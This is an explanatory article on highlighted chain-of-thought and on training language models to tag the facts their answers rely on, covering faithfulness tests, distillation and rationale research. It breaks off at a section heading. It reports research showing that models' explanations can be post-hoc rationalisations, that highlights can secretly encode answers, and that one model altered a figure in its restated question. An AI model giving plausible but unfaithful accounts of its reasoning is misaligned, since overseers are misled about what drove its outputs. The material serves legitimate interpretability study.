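# Training language models to highlight the facts behind their answers: benefits, risks and evidence

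## What explanatory highlights are and how prompting produces them

An explanatory highlight is a span of text that a language model marks as a fact its answer relies on. Highlights may appear in the question, the answer or both. Software usually shows them with a coloured background, so that a person checking a long answer can trace a statement back to the input. Language models seldom mark facts this way unasked. A developer can put worked examples (demonstrations) in the prompt, or train the model further until it marks facts without examples.

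*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes one well-documented format, highlighted chain of thought (HoT). It extends chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model first repeats the question with the key facts tagged, then writes its reasoning and tags the matching facts there too.

One of the paper's examples is this maths problem: let a, b, c and d be positive real numbers that add up to 10; find the maximum of ab²c³d⁴ if a = 10 and b = c = d = 0. The last clause makes the product zero. (It also contradicts the word "positive", though the answer key doesn't account for this.) With ordinary CoT, Google's Gemini left out the last clause when restating the problem, applied the standard method for maximising under a constraint, arrived at a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, d = 4 and answered 27,648. That is the right answer to the familiar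 version of the problem, which doesn't include the last clause. With HoT, Gemini highlighted b = c = d = 0 and answered 0.

On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues show a shorter version in which the model solves the problem by substituting the highlighted condition into the expression. The paper's fuller transcript shows that Gemini first tried a textbook inequality several times without success, then returned to the condition. So the example illustrates the format well, but it's weak evidence that the highlight produced the right answer.

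The coloured highlights start as XML tags, the paired labels in angle brackets that programmers use to mark up text. In a word problem about factory workers, the tagged question contains `<fact1>1 widget every 10 minutes</fact1>` and the tagged answer contains `<fact1>a widget every 10 minutes</fact1>`. The shared number links the two phrases even though their wording differs. A short script then replaces each tag with a coloured highlight (red for fact 1, green for fact 2, and so on).

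### The HoT recipe

Nguyen and colleagues began by hand-tagging 15 questions and their CoT answers from several datasets, covering arithmetic, logic and general question answering. In each question, they tagged only the facts, which their "leave-one-out principle" defines as key phrases whose removal would make the question unanswerable. They then found the phrases in each answer that referred to the same facts and tagged them with the same numbers. Every tag in an answer must match a tag in the question.

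The widget problem illustrates the rule. Sam, Jack and Tony assemble 68 widgets in a day, and the question is how long Tony takes per widget. Six phrases get tags: Sam's rate, the joint rate when Jack helps, Sam's 6 hours, Jack's 4 hours, Tony's 8-hour shift and the total of 68. Without "8-hour shift", for example, nobody could work out the answer, which is 30 minutes. Sam's dentist appointment and the remark that Tony is new and slower than the others get no tags because the answer doesn't depend on them.

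GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote ordinary CoT answers to eight randomly chosen questions for each dataset. With the 15 hand-tagged examples in its prompt, it tagged the questions and then the answers. Its instructions were to leave the original words unchanged and tag the shortest sufficient phrase. They also included a slightly different test of importance, which is whether swapping the phrase for its closest alternative would change the answer. The 8-hour shift passes both tests, since a 4-hour shift would change Tony's time to 15 minutes.

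The finished prompt contains the eight demonstrations, the new question and a short instruction, in that order. Each demonstration consists of a question, the same question with tags, and a tagged answer. The instruction is to repeat the new question with tags on the phrases most relevant to its final sentence, which the instruction quotes, and then to answer with references to the tagged phrases.

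An older version of the leave-one-out principle appears in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). The researchers trained small networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They then deleted one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. "Masterpiece" was the most important word for two of their three networks. Some words had negative importance. For example, a network judged one favourable review better without the word "shame".

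Li and colleagues measured whether a particular model's output changed, whereas HoT's rule depends on whether anyone could still answer the question. The two tests can give different results, as they did in the maths problem. The question can't be answered without the condition b = c = d = 0, so HoT's rule requires tagging it. But Gemini's CoT answer ignored the condition entirely, so deleting it would presumably not have changed the answer of 27,648.

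### What prompting costs

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, HoT beats CoT by two to three percentage points on average. However, new kinds of task need new demonstrations, because different datasets need highlights on different kinds of phrases. GPT-4o does much of the work of making these demonstrations, but the researchers still say that highlighting takes considerable human effort and that key facts may be hard even to define in some domains.

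HoT responses use more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write and by which providers usually charge. On five datasets with long inputs, the average response more than doubled, from 427 tokens with CoT to 926 with HoT. The reported overhead of 61.8% is lower because it measures the share of the HoT output taken up by the repeated question. The proportional increase is largest where the reasoning is short. On one set of reading-comprehension passages, the average response grew from 62 tokens to 469, of which 361 were the repeated passage and question. These counts exclude the demonstrations, which add to the input on every call.

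A model can also change a fact when it repeats the question. One passage listed 1,003 Korean immigrants, "802 men and 231 women and children", but those two figures add up to 1,033. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B replaced 231 with 201 in its restated question, which made the total correct, and then subtracted 201 from 802 to get 601. The answer key has 571, which is 802 minus the original 231. A reader who checked the answer against only the restated question would not have noticed the change.

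Small models make more basic errors. Llama-3.1-8B copied out the demonstrations in 5.9% of its answers on one dataset and 16.41% on another. It also tagged results it had just calculated, which by definition cannot link back to the question. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B often left out the tags entirely. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of these models, produced an endless run of tags (fact 6, fact 7 and so on) in 90% of its outputs on a set of trick puzzles, though it opened and closed each tag correctly. The authors interpret this as a failure to keep track of the format rather than a failure to reason, which seems right. All of these models are from 2024, and newer ones of the same size may well follow the format better.

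### Three ways to train a model to highlight

Training lets a model learn from examples beforehand instead of seeing them in the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example outputs and adjusts the model to make each successive token of an example more probable. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 3,187 highlighted answers written by Gemini-1.5-Pro, and the models then produced highlights without demonstrations in the prompt. SFT trains a model to produce outputs that resemble the examples, and its objective doesn't take into account how the model arrives at its own answers.

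In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rule that rewards only correct final answers does not directly reward good highlights. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a rule that scores explanations directly. The method inserts an extra factor into a prompt, then checks whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. It aims for explanations that mention the insertion if and only if the insertion changed the decision.

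Preference optimisation needs only pairs of outputs to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the other. A pair for the widget problem might contain one answer that highlights "8-hour shift" and another that highlights the dentist appointment. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that researchers have used this method to favour faithful explanations over unfaithful ones. Sun cautions that someone must first decide which explanation is faithful, and the measures available for that are proxies.

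### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard technical definitions of "plausible" and "faithful" explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

Suppose a model saw the widget problem in training, reproduces the answer, 30, from memory, and then highlights the six facts. These highlights are highly plausible because a careful person would mark the same facts, but they are unfaithful because the model didn't use those facts to produce its answer. Now suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question leans towards whichever option comes first, and highlights the letter A. That highlight would be faithful, but most readers would think it was a bug.

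"Faithful" has two meanings, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the input, where the output agrees with what the user supplied, from faithfulness to the model's reasoning. A highlight that copies a phrase from the question exactly is faithful to the input, but it may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. From here on, "faithful" means faithful to the model's reasoning, the sense that matters for explanation.

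The 2020 paper warns that when a system learns to explain itself from example explanations, plausibility is the dominating property and "there is no faithfulness guarantee". This applies directly to SFT. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the concern to large language models in general, calling their explanations "plausible by default" because of how developers train them. Neither argument shows that a given highlight is false, but they do mean that looking convincing is very weak evidence that a highlight is faithful.

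### The removal test and its two halves

Researchers usually check a highlight by changing the input and seeing how the model's output changes. Sun describes the two standard tests, which both compare against p(y | x), the probability that the model gives to its original answer y on the full input x. Necessity (also called comprehensiveness) is the drop from p(y | x) to p(y | x without h) when the highlighted text h is deleted. Sufficiency is tested by keeping only the highlighted text, and is high when p(y | h) stays close to p(y | x).

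A highlight can be necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse. Each of the six tagged phrases in the widget problem is necessary, but together they aren't sufficient, because without the rest of the problem nobody can tell who worked the 6 hours and who worked the 4. In a film review that contains both "dreadful" and "pathetic", either word alone may be enough for a verdict of "negative", so neither is necessary. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes this second pattern in models that explain their decisions about foreign-language text in English. The evidence a model cites can be enough to justify its label, even though the model could have reached the same label from other cues.

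Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested both necessity and sufficiency in eight set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models named fields in a form instead of marking spans of text, but the same tests apply. In one task, a model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors and named the three client details, out of 18, that had most influenced its choice. To test necessity, the researchers replaced one detail with a very different valid value, ran the model three times and counted how often the recommended advisor changed. To test sufficiency, they blanked out the other 17 details and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same.

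In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed detail scored higher on necessity than the lowest-scoring of the three named details. The same was true of sufficiency in 58.1% of responses. I discount these numbers somewhat.

These cases compare the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed details with the lowest-scoring of three named ones, each scored on three runs, so chance alone would produce some of them. A second task, in which the models rated the risk of user prompts, gives a finding that is harder to attribute to chance. The factor the models named most often when it was present was an attempted jailbreak, meaning an effort to talk a model out of its safety rules, but openly harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more measured influence on the ratings. A jailbreak is a natural thing for a safety monitor to name, so this is a fair example of an explanation that is more plausible than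 faithful.

The removal test has known weaknesses. Sun points out that deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model normally sees, so the output may change because the input is odd, regardless of what the deleted words meant. This is why Pawar and colleagues preferred to swap a client detail for another valid one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves at all, partly because the same model can give different explanations from one run to the next. That variation is a good reason to repeat the test rather than abandon it.

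For HoT highlights, the necessity half of the test can show that a phrase mattered to the answer, but not why the model tagged it. If "8-hour shift" is deleted from the widget problem, any model that works from the text will fail to reach 30. The phrase therefore passes whether the model tagged it because of its role in the calculation or because thousands of training examples had tags around numbers with units.

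That gap already exists when the prompt includes demonstrations. Training could narrow or widen it, depending on what the training rewards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the HoT researchers planned to train models to write highlights directly. Their small fine-tuned models already do so without demonstrations in the prompt, but it is unclear whether such training teaches a model to report what it used or only to write in the format.

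## Why a trained highlight can differ from what the model used

Prompting a model to highlight facts means including demonstrations in every call. A developer can avoid that by training the model to respond as if it had read them, a method known as context distillation. The main experiments on this method tested general instructions, games and maths rather than highlights, but it would apply to highlights with little change. Its main limitation would also apply. The training compares one output with another, and a reader can't tell from either output what the model relied on.

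### Moving a prompt into the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), researchers at Anthropic, introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant improved their models' behaviour, but its 4,600 words filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could take in at once.

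The obvious alternative is to fine-tune a model on the 14 conversations, but that has a different effect. If a prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model will predict 64 next. If a developer fine-tunes the model on that list instead, the model won't expect 64 straight away, though it will pick up the counting pattern once a sequence gets going. Distillation aims to keep the effect of having the prompt present. Its loss is:

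L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and X is text from a large corpus. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The loss falls as the trained model's predictions without the prompt get closer to the original model's predictions with it. Human raters slightly preferred the fully prompted model, choosing it over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

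*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned this into a method for specific tasks. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with a detailed prompt. An "answer extractor" removes anything the student shouldn't copy, such as intermediate reasoning, and the student (the same model with a shorter prompt) learns to reproduce the rest. On ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. The student, which saw only the raw question, improved from 9.0 before distillation to 34.7 afterwards, recovering about three quarters of the prompt's benefit with 11.1 times fewer tokens.

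Both methods train on text that the student didn't write. Once in use, the student has to continue its own text, and a small model that has only copied well-formed tags gets no practice at recovering from one it forgot to close. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) deal with this mismatch in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. Their student writes an answer y to a question x without the prompt c. The teacher, which has the prompt, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point along the student's answer:

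L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

Training lowers the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% with no prompt, 66.4% with an optimised prompt, 71.0% after the older kind of distillation and 76.3% after the new kind. It is slightly odd that the student scored higher after distillation than with its own prompt, but it trained on questions from the same medical dataset, so part of the gain may come from practice on that kind of question.

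There is a decent case for training models to highlight. Calls would no longer need to include the eight HoT demonstrations. Small models that copy the demonstrations or omit the tags could learn the format properly. A developer could also score each highlight and train on the scores, whereas with prompting they can influence highlights mainly through the choice of demonstrations.

Distillation shortens the input by removing the demonstrations, but the student still learns to repeat the question, which takes up most of the output on long passages. A developer could have the extractor remove the repeated question and keep only the tagged answer, but the student would then learn to write tags without first writing the text that led the teacher to them.

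*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that each new context needs its own round of optimisation, which is too slow for interactive use. Snell and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the losses for several prompts and training on them together. Leaving the old prompt in place as a precaution may also do harm, since *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that restoring the prompt after on-policy distillation can make a model perform worse. A modified training method reduced that harm in 12 of 14 set-ups, by 7.2 percentage points on average.

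### What each training signal rewards

Suppose a developer wants a model to highlight "8-hour shift" in the widget problem when and only when it uses the length of the shift. The developer could train the model to imitate a teacher's tags, or reward it for answering correctly, using the correct format or passing a removal test.

Imitation uses the standard SFT loss, which is −Σ log p_θ(tₖ | x, t₁ … tₖ₋₁) for a tagged output with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. Every term is conditioned on the full question x, never on the question with "8-hour shift" deleted, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model's answer depends on that phrase. The same is true of both distillation losses above. A perfect student would reproduce the teacher's tags even if they were unfaithful.

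A reward for the correct final answer doesn't depend on anything before the answer. In a simple form of RL, each update multiplies the reward by the gradient of log p(tags, answer | x), where x is the input. This log-probability is the sum of log p(tags | x) and log p(answer | x, tags), so the same reward multiplies the gradients of both terms. If a model recalls the answer 30 from memory after tagging six sensible phrases, training reinforces the tags along with the answer. It would reinforce a tag on the dentist appointment just as strongly. Rewarding accuracy could favour good tags indirectly, if tagging a fact makes the model more likely to use it, but the model can earn the reward without using the facts it tags.

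A short script can compute a format reward. It might check that every tag closes, that every tag number in the answer also appears in the question, and that the repeated question matches the original word for word. The last check would have caught Llama's change of 231 immigrants to 201. These simple checks fix real errors, but a model that tagged random phrases with matching numbers would still get the full reward.

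The removal test, by contrast, measures the model's own behaviour. The necessity score, one possible reward, compares two probabilities from the model being trained, so it depends on what influences that model. SelfCite, a method for training models to cite sources, uses a reward of this kind, and counterfactual training applies the same principle to factors that researchers insert into a prompt.

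A model can score well on a removal reward without choosing better highlights. Highlighting the entire question would score very well, so the developer has to add a penalty for length. Training can also raise the score by making the answer depend more on whatever the model already highlights. This would be welcome if the model highlights "8-hour shift", but if it highlights the dentist appointment, the highlight would be faithful and the model would be worse.

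An invented example shows how the signals differ. Models A and B answer the same 100 questions. They write identical answers, tag the same single phrase for each question and give the teacher's tags the same probabilities.

| What the developer measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average imitation loss on the tags | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct final answers | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Well-formed tags | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
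| Answers that change when the tagged phrase is deleted | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Suppose models A and B give the same answers and highlight the same facts, but only A relies on those facts. They would score equally on imitation, accuracy and format, so training on any of these scores does not favour A's behaviour over B's. B may be recalling answers from its training data or using another cue that usually accompanies the right answer. If B's highlights would stay the same whatever drove its answers, readers can't use them to tell what it relied on.

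A's 90 and B's 10 are hard to interpret without a control, such as deleting a random phrase of similar length. If that changes 88 of A's answers, then A is fragile and its tags are barely better than random ones. B's low figure may also be partly due to redundancy, because two phrases can carry the same information, like "dreadful" and "pathetic" in the film review. Keeping only the tagged phrase, which is the sufficiency half of the test, would help show whether that phrase is redundant or irrelevant.

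A similar problem arose when Snell and colleagues trained a student model to carry out four classification tasks, with a number in the prompt indicating which one to do. The teacher model saw full instructions, while the student saw only the number and the text to classify. When each number always came with the same kind of text in training, the student was 68% accurate with the right number and 61% accurate with the wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the kind of text and ignoring the number. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text across numbers, the student was 70% accurate with the right number and 16% accurate with the wrong one. The two students performed almost equally with the right number, so it took a test with the wrong number to show that the second was using it.

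### Why no fixed set of labels is faithful for every model

Experts can't tag a few thousand questions with the "true" reasons and train every model on the result, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In the toy example, the label "this phrase drove the answer" would usually be right for Model A and usually wrong for Model B, although the question, the answer and the phrase are the same.

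*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, argues more generally that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they cannot supply faithful explanations as training labels. They can instead describe how a sensible person would reach the correct answer. That description is least useful when the model gets the answer wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation.

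Testing whether explanations help users doesn't show whether they reflect what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the system reached its answer.

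Researchers can plant a cause themselves, but they must run the model before they know whether a faithful explanation should mention it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* explains that an insertion that changes one model's decision may not affect another's, so the researchers built a separate dataset for each model. Labels can also become outdated during training. If a label records that Model B ignored the shift length, and training then teaches B to use it, the label is no longer accurate. Recomputing the reward at each training step avoids this but requires extra runs of the model.

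Jacovi and Goldberg argue against a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness, since almost any method fails on some input. They favour measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and they do not conclude that faithful explanation is hopeless. Counts such as 90 and 10 out of 100 suit that approach, though the developer still has to decide what count is high enough.

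### What tagging before the answer guarantees

HoT places the tagged question before the answer, but the tags may not have shaped the answer. Sun distinguishes three arrangements in the literature. A model can predict and then explain, explain and then predict, or learn to do both within one shared framework. HoT follows the second order but uses a single model throughout, which makes the order weaker evidence that the tags shaped the answer.

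Given a question x, a model that writes tags t and then an answer y produces them with probability p(t | x) × p(y | x, t). Because the tags come first, they cannot be a reaction to the written answer, but the answer can draw on them. The second factor still includes x, so the model can also ignore the tags and work from the untagged text. The model's internal state could already contain the answer before it writes the first tag.

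At least some models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and recovered the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the models changed their answers. When the new answer was wrong, some of the reasoning contained false premises that supported it, some drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and a considerable share did both.

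Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much the same in models deciding whether to call an external tool. A probe could often predict the decision from the model's activations, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often justified the reversal in the reasoning that followed. In such a case, a highlight would be a post-rationalisation even though it appears before the answer.

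Other models appear to work their answers out as they go. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their reasoning on 200 school maths problems and asked for the answer at once. The models computed towards the answer step by step, with little sign that they had settled it beforehand. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can abstain from acting, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, little better than the 0.631 of a text-only baseline. Its score jumped to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, though by then it may have been picking up a decision that the model had just written down.

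Task difficulty probably explains part of this disagreement. A model can choose a tool without step-by-step reasoning, but it's less likely to solve a multi-step sum that way. Difficulty explains the result on abstaining less well, since abstaining is also a choice between actions.

Even the encouraging maths result gives only limited reassurance about highlights, because it concerns reasoning steps, which produce intermediate results that later steps can build on. The tagged question in HoT copies the input and adds labels, so the model could ignore it and still work step by step afterwards. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) directly compared explaining before answering with explaining afterwards, and found that explaining first did not make explanations more faithful. The paper suggests this is because the models could do the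 tasks without reasoning in advance.

### Hiding everything except the highlight

If the trouble is that the model can still read the untagged text, one solution is to take that text away. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) did this in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, years before chain-of-thought prompting. Their system has two networks. A selector marks some words of the input, and a predictor receives only those words and makes the decision. (This literature usually calls the marked words a "rationale".)

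The researchers trained both networks together on reviews from a beer website, with no examples of good highlights. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't, and let enc(z, x) be the predictor's output from the kept words. The cost for a review with true rating y is:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared error makes the selected words sufficient for the prediction. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for every word kept, and the λ₂ term adds one for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. Five consecutive words in the middle of a review involve two switches, whereas five isolated words involve ten. Because the selector samples its choices at random, training minimises the expected sum of the three terms over those choices.

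The design worked well. For a beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a system that used attention weights (the weights a network places on different words as it combines them). The design also seemed to ensure faithfulness, because a word that never reaches the predictor cannot affect what the predictor does with the text it receives.

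It doesn't show why the selector chose those words. The selector reads the whole review and may work out the answer itself.

### When the selection encodes the answer

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the simplest case. Suppose the label is either 0 or 1. The selector predicts the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor can then be right every time by using only the word's position. The highlight is sufficient and as short as possible, but its content is irrelevant to the prediction, a failure the paper calls degeneration.

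*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example, using an existing method called L2X on images of handwritten digits. When the selector could reveal only one pixel, the predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value contains too little information about a digit's shape to explain this accuracy, but the selector can encode the digit in its choice of which pixel to reveal. Choosing among 784 positions can transmit up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

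They also proved that this follows from the training objective. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as classes, then under an objective that penalizes each selected feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per example. A highlight that encodes the label scores better than one that shows the evidence for the label, because it uses fewer features.

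The same paper describes a subtler failure, in which the highlight omits the fact that determined which other facts matter. Suppose a patient has chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of death; if it's normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector reads the troponin result and passes on only the relevant scan. The predictor can infer from the type of scan whether troponin was abnormal, so it doesn't need the result itself. A doctor would see a highlight that looks sensible but omits the troponin result.

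Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes in ordinary text classifiers. They trained a separate network to predict a system's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words themselves. For the system of Lei and colleagues, the network was correct 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on four-way news classification, where chance is 25%. The pattern therefore contains information that a predictor could exploit, but this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. The pattern may also correlate with the label for harmless reasons, such as where reviewers tend to put their verdicts.

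Jacovi and Goldberg's most relevant example for trained highlights, which involves no code, is a fictional film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector trained on human highlights wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. People avoid giving that as a reason, so the selector passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classifies the review as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a hidden extra step, since the system predicts, selects and then predicts again. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor used, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict.

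Training a language model on human-looking tags creates the same incentive with fewer constraints. HoT never hides the untagged text, so the model doesn't need to encode the answer in the tags. A developer couldn't fix this by hiding everything outside the tags, because tagged phrases, like the six in the widget problem, often don't contain enough information to answer the question.

### Proposed repairs

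*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector is trained to help the predictor and make this third network fail. If the selector keeps only the first or last word as a signal, nearly all of the real evidence remains in the words left out, so the third network can predict the label and the selector is penalized.

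The researchers tested this on a selector that predicts the label before choosing words, a design that makes codes especially easy. On reviews about a beer's appearance, highlights averaging eight words gave 87.0% accuracy, but a network trained on the remaining words reached 85.8%, so most of the evidence was outside the highlights. Adding the opponent to training lowered accuracy to 85.3% with the highlights and 73.6% with the remaining words. This is a clear improvement for a small loss of accuracy, though plenty of evidence is still outside the highlights.

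Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor on random subsets of the input. Which pixels appear then carries no information about the digit, so the predictor has no code to learn. A selector that later signals the digit with one pixel gets no useful prediction in return. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) restricts the selector, which must choose features step by step without seeing the full input. This prevents it from working out the answer from the full input and then choosing features that signal it.

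Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that earlier repairs can fail, and that selection can create a false pattern even when the data has none. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to keep them more often in positive ones, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. The predictor's feedback then encourages the selector to keep more of them. In one of the paper's real examples, the whole highlight for a positive beer review is a single full stop.

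To show how easily predictors learn such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained one on random snippets amounting to 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same snippets, so they contained little real sentiment. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, and much of it is probably overfitting. But a selector learns from the predictor during training, so a pattern that works only on the training data can still cause it to select the wrong text. Liu and colleagues' fix adds an attacker that searches for text that pushes the predictor towards the wrong label, then trains the predictor to treat that text as uninformative.

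Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose changing what the highlight is claimed to show. In their "predict-select-verify" design, the predictor reads the full text and decides. A selector then finds a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor would make the same decision from the highlight alone. The highlight is presented as evidence for a decision already made, rather than as the basis of that decision. This design also avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with hiding text.

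That arrangement is honest, and a language model could follow it by answering first and tagging afterwards. However, the verification step tests only sufficiency, so it can miss other words the model used. "Disappointed" would pass if the word alone leads the predictor to "negative", but the reader still wouldn't learn about the role of "Iran". Detecting that requires the necessity half of the removal test, applied to words both inside and outside the highlight.

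### Training on human highlights

Human highlights might still be useful training data even if they aren't faithful labels, because they could steer a model towards relevant text. A human-looking highlight would then describe that model more accurately. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether such steering improves performance. They trained four language models, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. For some tasks people had highlighted the relevant words, and for others the researchers reused existing word labels.

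This training adds a second loss to the usual one, which compares the model's label with the correct label. The second loss compares the attention weights in the model's last layer with the highlighted words. It therefore applies directly to the model's internals, unlike SFT on tags, which scores only the text the model writes.

Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. ModernBERT gained most often, on 8 tasks, while BERT and GPT-Neo gained on 6 each. Each result averages only three training runs, and the gains were consistent across runs in about 10 of the 56 combinations, half of them with BERT. The best result was in argument detection, where the training raised BERT's score by 14% on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

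Kamp and colleagues also found that how informative a highlight was did not predict how much it helped, although they had expected the most informative highlights to help most. They measured informativeness by sufficiency, using the model's confidence in the correct label. Within individual examples, there was even some tendency for models to do better where the surrounding text added more to their confidence. The researchers conclude that sufficiency reflects how the surrounding words interact with the highlight, and is a poor guide to which highlights a model can learn from.

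These are small models by current standards, and the study measured classification performance rather than faithfulness. Attention is also an uncertain proxy for influence, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* notes, so a model whose attention matches the human highlights may still base its answer on something else. A developer who trains on human highlights, hoping to align the model's reasons with them, would still need to run the removal test.

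## Fine-tuning experiments with highlighted and tagged answers

Fine-tuning a model on highlighted answers could make its answers more accurate and produce highlights that show what those answers are based on. The experiments so far mostly measure accuracy. Some of the gains are large, but several things change when a model learns to highlight, and it takes some work to tell which ones improved accuracy.

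### Accuracy gains from prompting

Before training any models, Nguyen and colleagues compared HoT and CoT prompts on 22 datasets, using up to five large models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. On average, HoT beat CoT by 2.61 percentage points in arithmetic, 2.58 in question answering and reading comprehension, 2.53 in logical reasoning and 2.03 in hard tasks, most of which had long inputs.

The biggest gain came on puzzles and maths problems with an unexpected twist, like the one in which b, c and d are all zero. The paper reports a gain of 11.38 points, but one of the averages behind that figure is wrong. One Gemini model's CoT scores on the three datasets were 65.00, 41.12 and 44.00, which average 50.04, not the 40.50 printed in the paper. With the correct average, the gain is about 9.0 points, which is still by far the largest.

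HoT lowered the average scores of two less capable models over 13 datasets, by 0.22 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 points for Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The effect varied widely between datasets. The Llama model gained 13.78 points on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but lost 10.02 on questions about dates. Results like these are the main reason to try fine-tuning small models.

HoT makes the model repeat the question as well as tag it. To separate the two, Nguyen and colleagues tested four models on six datasets with some parts of the recipe missing. Averaging their results over the four models gives:

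| Format | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CoT | 81.5 |
| Question repeated, no tags | 83.2 |
| Question repeated, tags in the question only | 83.2 |
| Question repeated, tags in the answer only | 83.3 |
| HoT (question repeated, tags in both) | 85.6 |

Repeating the question raises the average score by 1.7 points, and tagging only the question or only the answer adds almost nothing more. The remaining 2.4 points appear only when the tags link the question and the answer. These averages don't really support the researchers' conclusion that each component helps independently.

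Much of this result comes from Gemini-1.5-Pro on AQUA, which weakens the evidence for linking facts, the central idea of HoT. The model scored 83.0% with CoT, between 70% and 72% with the three intermediate formats, and 89.5% with HoT. It's hard to see why repeating a question would lower a strong model's score by 13 points, so something incidental may have gone wrong in those runs. Without AQUA, repeating the question adds 1.9 points and the full set of tags adds another 1.6.

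A larger comparison covers 17 datasets and five runs of each of the two Gemini models. CoT averaged 85.4%, repeating the question 85.9% and HoT 87.2%. Tags probably help large models by between 1 and 2.5 points, and repetition accounts for a substantial part of HoT's advantage.

### Scrambled tags

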